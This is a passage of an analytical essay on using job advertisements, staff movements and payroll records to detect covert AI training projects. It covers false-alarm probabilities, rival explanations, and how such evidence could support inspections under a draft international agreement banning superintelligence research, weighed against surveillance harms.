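Suppose eight of the ten false alarms come from expanding companies, 40% of which apply for power, while the other two have the usual 5% chance of an application. About 3.3 false alarms a year then come with an application. The number of true alarms with an application is still 0.9, so the probability that such an alarm is true is only about 21%. Among organizations that have already set off an alarm, the likelihood ratio of an application falls from 10 to about 1.5.

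More signals of the same kind will not solve the problem. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, explains that positive results that share a cause carry only as much weight as a smaller, "effective" number of independent results. In the simplest case, n equally correlated signals count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two. Ten signals with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as fewer than two independent ones. An analyst who finds ten suggestive advertisements, a new office and a power application may be seeing twelve signs of the same expansion.

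The assumed likelihood ratio of 10 could also be too high. A cluster of 8,000 H100 chips needs only around 10 megawatts, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more capacity than that. Even a thorough study of a data center may not reveal who uses it, as Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A covert state project might not apply to a utility for power, because a government could generate its own.

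The best second signal is one that the most likely innocent explanation would not account for. For example, if the employer may be a cloud company, as Tallow Creek might have been, a good second signal is a vacancy for someone to filter web-scale text. Even with a modest likelihood ratio, such a vacancy could be more useful than a nominally stronger signal that a cloud company's growth would also cause.

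### Rival explanations and tests set in advance

Before searching for more evidence, the analyst should list the other explanations for an alarm and work out what else to expect if each were true.

| Rival explanation | What else should appear |
|---|---|
| More cloud customers | Vacancies for account managers and customer support |
| Replacements for people who left | Recent departures on profiles, with little change in headcount |
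| Reposted advertisements | Old identification numbers or identical text |
| Work on an announced model | The model or its team named in the advertisements |
| A classification error | The same key phrase in advertisements for unrelated jobs |

These rival explanations affect the calculation because "no undisclosed project" covers several situations. A fast-growing organization may have a high chance of a false alarm, while a stable one has almost none. The overall false-alarm rate depends on how common each kind is, which the analyst may not know. *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods* illustrates this with a coin that could belong to Alice or Bob. Alice has two different coins, so the probability of heads if the coin is hers depends on which one she tossed. An analyst who doesn't know the mix of rival explanations can repeat the calculation with different plausible mixes and report a range.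 In the hiring example, uncertainty about clustering alone gives a range of 2% to 15%.

The analyst should then write down what result would count against this interpretation, and set a deadline for it. Suppose that a developer training its own model has a 70% chance of posting at least two advertisements for web-scale text work in the three months after an alarm, and that other organizations have a 20% chance. The probability of a training effort would then rise from 15% to about 38% if the advertisements appear, and fall to about 6% if they don't.

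The probabilities after each of the two results, weighted by how likely that result is, average to the original 15%. This is true of any fair test, so an analyst who expects every possible result to strengthen the case has made a mistake. The mistake is easy to make with hiring data, because an advertisement can seem to confirm a project, while a missing one can seem to confirm that the organization is hiding it. An analyst who treats missing advertisements as a sign of masking must also treat advertisements that do appear as evidence against masking.

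An analyst with many alarms and limited time also has to decide which to investigate first. *Automated Biosurveillance Data from England and Wales, 1991–2011* suggests that, for large surveillance systems, ranking the alarms correctly is arguably more important than achieving a particular error rate. Enki and colleagues rank alarms with a score that divides the excess over the expected count by the excess needed for an alarm. In the example, 11 advertisements score 1 and 18 score 2.

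### A short form for reporting a finding

*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a paper on AI-written text in academic publishing, recommends that a report state its starting assumptions, what evidence was used and what was missing, and the resulting probability. It also recommends allowing "insufficient evidence" as a finding, because guesses about rare violations are mostly wrong and each wrong guess harms someone who followed the rules. A false report of a secret AI project could similarly damage a company or provoke a rival government.

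The following form applies this advice to an invented cloud company on the analyst's list.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signal | 12 distinct large-scale-training advertisements in September; average 4, alarm at 11. Power records and employee profiles not yet checked. |
| Rival explanations | More cloud customers (the likeliest), replacements for people who left, reposted advertisements. |
| Probability | 15% that an unannounced training effort has begun if advertisements are independent, 2% if clustering doubles their variance. Both figures assume three efforts a year among 300 organizations, a 60% chance of an alarm and no masking. |
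| Next check | Count advertisements for web-scale text work until December 31. Two or more would raise the 15% to about 38%; fewer would lower it to about 6%. |

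## Using hiring data to check compliance with an AI agreement

An analyst who estimates a 15% chance of a secret training effort can do little except look for more evidence. Governments that had signed an agreement to limit AI development could ask questions, interview staff and send inspectors. Scher and colleagues have drafted such an agreement, though they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Proposals of this kind mostly cover chips and buildings, and few include much about tracking people.

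### What the proposals ask for

Koopmanschap and Barten compared how eight proposals would find hidden computing facilities. Six include satellites, five protect whistleblowers, and four include interviews or human intelligence (information from spies and other personal sources). Only two, the draft agreement and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would monitor where researchers work. Both come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so they provide less independent support for the idea than proposals from two separate groups would. The comparison lists *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, as including whistleblowers and interviews but not employment monitoring.

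The draft agreement would ban very large training runs and research that brings the world closer to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Under Article IX, each member state would need an agency that knows the domestic researchers working close to the banned topics and explains the rules to them. The draft would also allow, but not require, an international body to monitor the employment of these researchers and of people who used to work on the banned topics.

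Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent. It is a better precedent for supporting specialists than for monitoring them. But support could make monitoring easier, because people who depend on a grant have a reason to report what they are doing. An AI agreement would put many researchers out of work, and it might be worth asking about any who turned down such a grant without taking another known job.

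Interviews would be quicker to introduce than most technical checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programs in less than a year, assuming political commitment comparable to the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### Where hiring evidence ranks

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research and ranks those for finding covert projects. Whistleblowers come first, followed by intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets and then intelligence gathering to identify unknown ones. Interviews and search warrants come next, and lie detectors and sting operations are at the bottom. The ranking is an informal judgment of costs and benefits, since nobody has tested these methods on a covert AI project.

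Scher doesn't list hiring data as a separate method, but suggests under intelligence gathering on known targets that financial intelligence could detect hiring. Bank records might show that an obscure company that never advertises jobs is paying several known specialists. However, a state could move scientists to a secret laboratory and keep paying them through their old university. Two of the eight proposals include financial intelligence, but Koopmanschap and Barten classify it as a way to control the supply of new chips, not to find staff.

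Scher expects open sources to catch mainly people who are not hiding their work. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches published science for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and an AI inspectorate could do the same with research papers and job advertisements. It might find a start-up that had misunderstood the rules, but probably not a covert state project.

People who turn down a secret job are potential whistleblowers. The draft agreement would protect anyone with relevant information, including contractors and suppliers, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that stops them from reporting a violation. Member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also points to an American program that pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues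 warn that other countries might see such rewards as paying citizens to betray their own governments.

In a sting operation, investigators could pose as recruiters for a covert project to see who was willing to join. This would be intrusive, but it could also deter people whom investigators never contacted, because a researcher who received a private offer would not know whether it came from a real project or from the police.

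### How a ban changes the signal

Established AI developers now routinely advertise jobs in large-scale training, so one more advertisement means little. Under a ban, hardly anyone could lawfully offer such a job, so an advertisement for one would be strong evidence of a violation or a serious misunderstanding. But a covert project would be foolish to post one. Inspectors could learn almost nothing from an absence of advertisements, because law-abiding organizations and covert projects would both stop advertising.

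The draft agreement allows companies to run existing models, develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, and carry out training runs of limited size, with supervision for the larger ones, so employers would still need chip-level programmers and some people who can train models. An advertisement for those skills could come from a lawful business or from a covert project using one as cover.

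Job moves by known specialists would eventually become more informative, because someone leaving an AI developer would have fewer lawful places to use the same skills. When the ban began, thousands of researchers might look for new work within a few months, so an unexplained career gap would be normal. Later, inspectors could look for specialists whose employer nobody could identify. If they monitored 5,000 people and could not account for 2% of them, they would have 100 names, most of them probably people who had retired, fallen ill or changed careers. Ten people with complementary skills living in the same small town would be a much better lead.

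Any such list would also become outdated because it would not include people who learned the work after the ban, and a government could train them inside a closed institution. Scher expects that if AI systems could do most of the research themselves, a covert project would need computing power but hardly any human experts.

Scher guesses that if frontier AI research were banned, legal penalties, social stigma and lost investment would reduce it to about 1 to 10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban. If the number of researchers fell by the same proportion, the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would shrink to between 50 and 500. Teams of that size have built recent models such as DeepSeek-V4. Even a very effective ban could therefore leave enough people for a serious covert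 project, especially if one government brought them together. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a government is to do this, and the AI Futures Project is very uncertain about covert projects.

### Declared organizations and covert projects

An agreement would probably require organizations capable of banned research to declare themselves and accept monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could continue to serve existing models. Inspectors could ask for their internal records instead of guessing their staffing from job advertisements. Scher mentions meeting notes, code changes and computing logs, and it would make sense to add payrolls. Inspectors could also work on site full time, as inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

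Payrolls would be most useful alongside other records. Some employers already use network activity and door-entry logs to check whether staff secretly have second jobs. An engineer who draws a salary but rarely enters the building or changes any code might be on sick leave or working on a covert project. But payrolls do not show what people are working on. Scher thinks the best checks on declared organizations would be automated reviews of their code and of how they use their models.

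A less intrusive method is to have five or more employees from different divisions sign a statement that no banned research is under way. This would cost little and would put the signatories at personal risk if the statement were false. Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary, which could presumably choose signatories who didn't know about the research.

A covert project has no declared payroll to inspect, and its own government may be falsifying the records. Under the draft agreement, each state's agency would keep in touch with its own researchers, so a cheating government could falsely report that a scientist worked on medical software. Foreign governments would need another source, such as an interview or a bank record, to discover the lie. The draft also forbids states from deliberately hiding activity from satellites and similar intelligence methods, but it is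 unclear whether this would cover false identity cards like those in China's lithography project.

### From a signal to an inspection

The draft agreement includes several responses to a suspected violation. The last column of the table is a judgment about what hiring evidence could reasonably support and is not part of the draft.

| Response | Rule in the draft | Hiring evidence that could justify it |
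|---|---|---|
| Question to another government | It must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain within five days | Several known specialists have no identifiable employer |
| Interview | The United States and China conduct interviews, and the researcher's home state may oversee them | A specialist's stated job conflicts with other records |
| Inspection of a suspected site | The governing council must agree, and the host must then give access within 24 hours | Staff moves and evidence of chips or electricity use lead to the same address |

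Inspectors need a location, but hiring evidence usually identifies only people or employers. A job advertisement may give an address, but it could be that of a recruitment office far from the chips. A question or an interview is therefore a more suitable first response than an inspection. It also lets the other government offer an innocent explanation, such as a new hospital project, that inspectors can check.

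The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in any one country. In the earlier example of 300 organizations, hiring data produced about 10 false alarms a year, or about 103 if advertisements clustered. If all those organizations were in one country, inspecting a site after every alarm would take at least half the allowance, or more than five times the allowance if advertisements clustered. A ban would change these numbers, but inspectors would still need to save their visits for cases with evidence from several sources.

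Politics could block even a well-supported inspection request. The council would begin with the United States and China as members and approve inspections by consensus, so either country could presumably veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention is formally stricter, because a member cannot refuse a short-notice inspection that another member demands, but according to Scher, no member has ever demanded one.

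Mistakes could have serious consequences because the draft would allow a state to sabotage computers or attack facilities, as a last resort, if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. Hiring evidence alone should never come close to justifying this, because nearly every pattern in it can have an ordinary business explanation.

### Objections and safeguards

Employment monitoring would affect thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, many of them listed only because of research that was legal when they did it. A government could use the list to punish critics or stop people from leaving the country, and researchers might avoid lawful fields close to the banned ones. Scher warns that governments could misuse the methods in his catalog for political repression and to suppress legitimate research. He considers whistleblower programs much less open to such abuse.

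Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers could help authoritarian governments. They reply that superintelligence would be a greater danger, since it might give one to ten people control of the world's most powerful technology. This argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is realistic. Even for them, it supports the agreement as a whole, not employment monitoring in particular. If whistleblowers and chip inspections would catch nearly all the same violations, the extra surveillance would be hard to justify.

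The value of weak evidence is also disputed. Scher suggests that even unreliable lie-detector results could help by prompting further investigation. Hiring signals could do the same, but an investigation can harm the person under suspicion. Inspectors could reduce that harm by checking records they already hold before contacting anyone, and by setting a deadline for closing a case.

Suspicion could easily fall on people because of their nationality. Article IX would select researchers by what they have worked on, which is fairer, but existing laws and habits could influence how officials apply it. American export rules already treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export that needs a license. Relying on someone's origins and career is risky. Strider listed scientists who had returned to China from Los Alamos, but tied only a minority of them to weapons or defense organizations.

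Scher and colleagues would let the home state oversee interviews of its researchers to prevent misconduct by foreign officials. But a researcher who knew about a covert state project and feared the government could hardly speak freely in front of its representatives. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* instead recommends interviews in neutral places with guarantees of privacy and safety. This seems more likely to produce honest answers, although a government could still threaten the researcher's relatives at home.

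Personnel records can also expose legitimate secrets. A payroll that lists job titles could reveal a company's next product or its best engineers, and a military laboratory's staff list would interest foreign intelligence services. Under the draft agreement, inspectors must protect confidential information and pass on only what is relevant to compliance. Scher and colleagues also suggest adopting the intelligence-sharing rule that nobody may pass on information without permission from the agency that supplied it.

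Another part of the draft undermines this protection by requiring the international body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Each government could therefore see payrolls from the other country's companies and use the names to recruit their specialists. It would be safer for inspectors to keep the names and tell the governments only how many specialists were unaccounted for, until other evidence justified identifying them. But the two governments would then have to trust the inspectors' count, and the draft gives them the raw information because Scher and colleagues expect each to insist on doing its own analysis.
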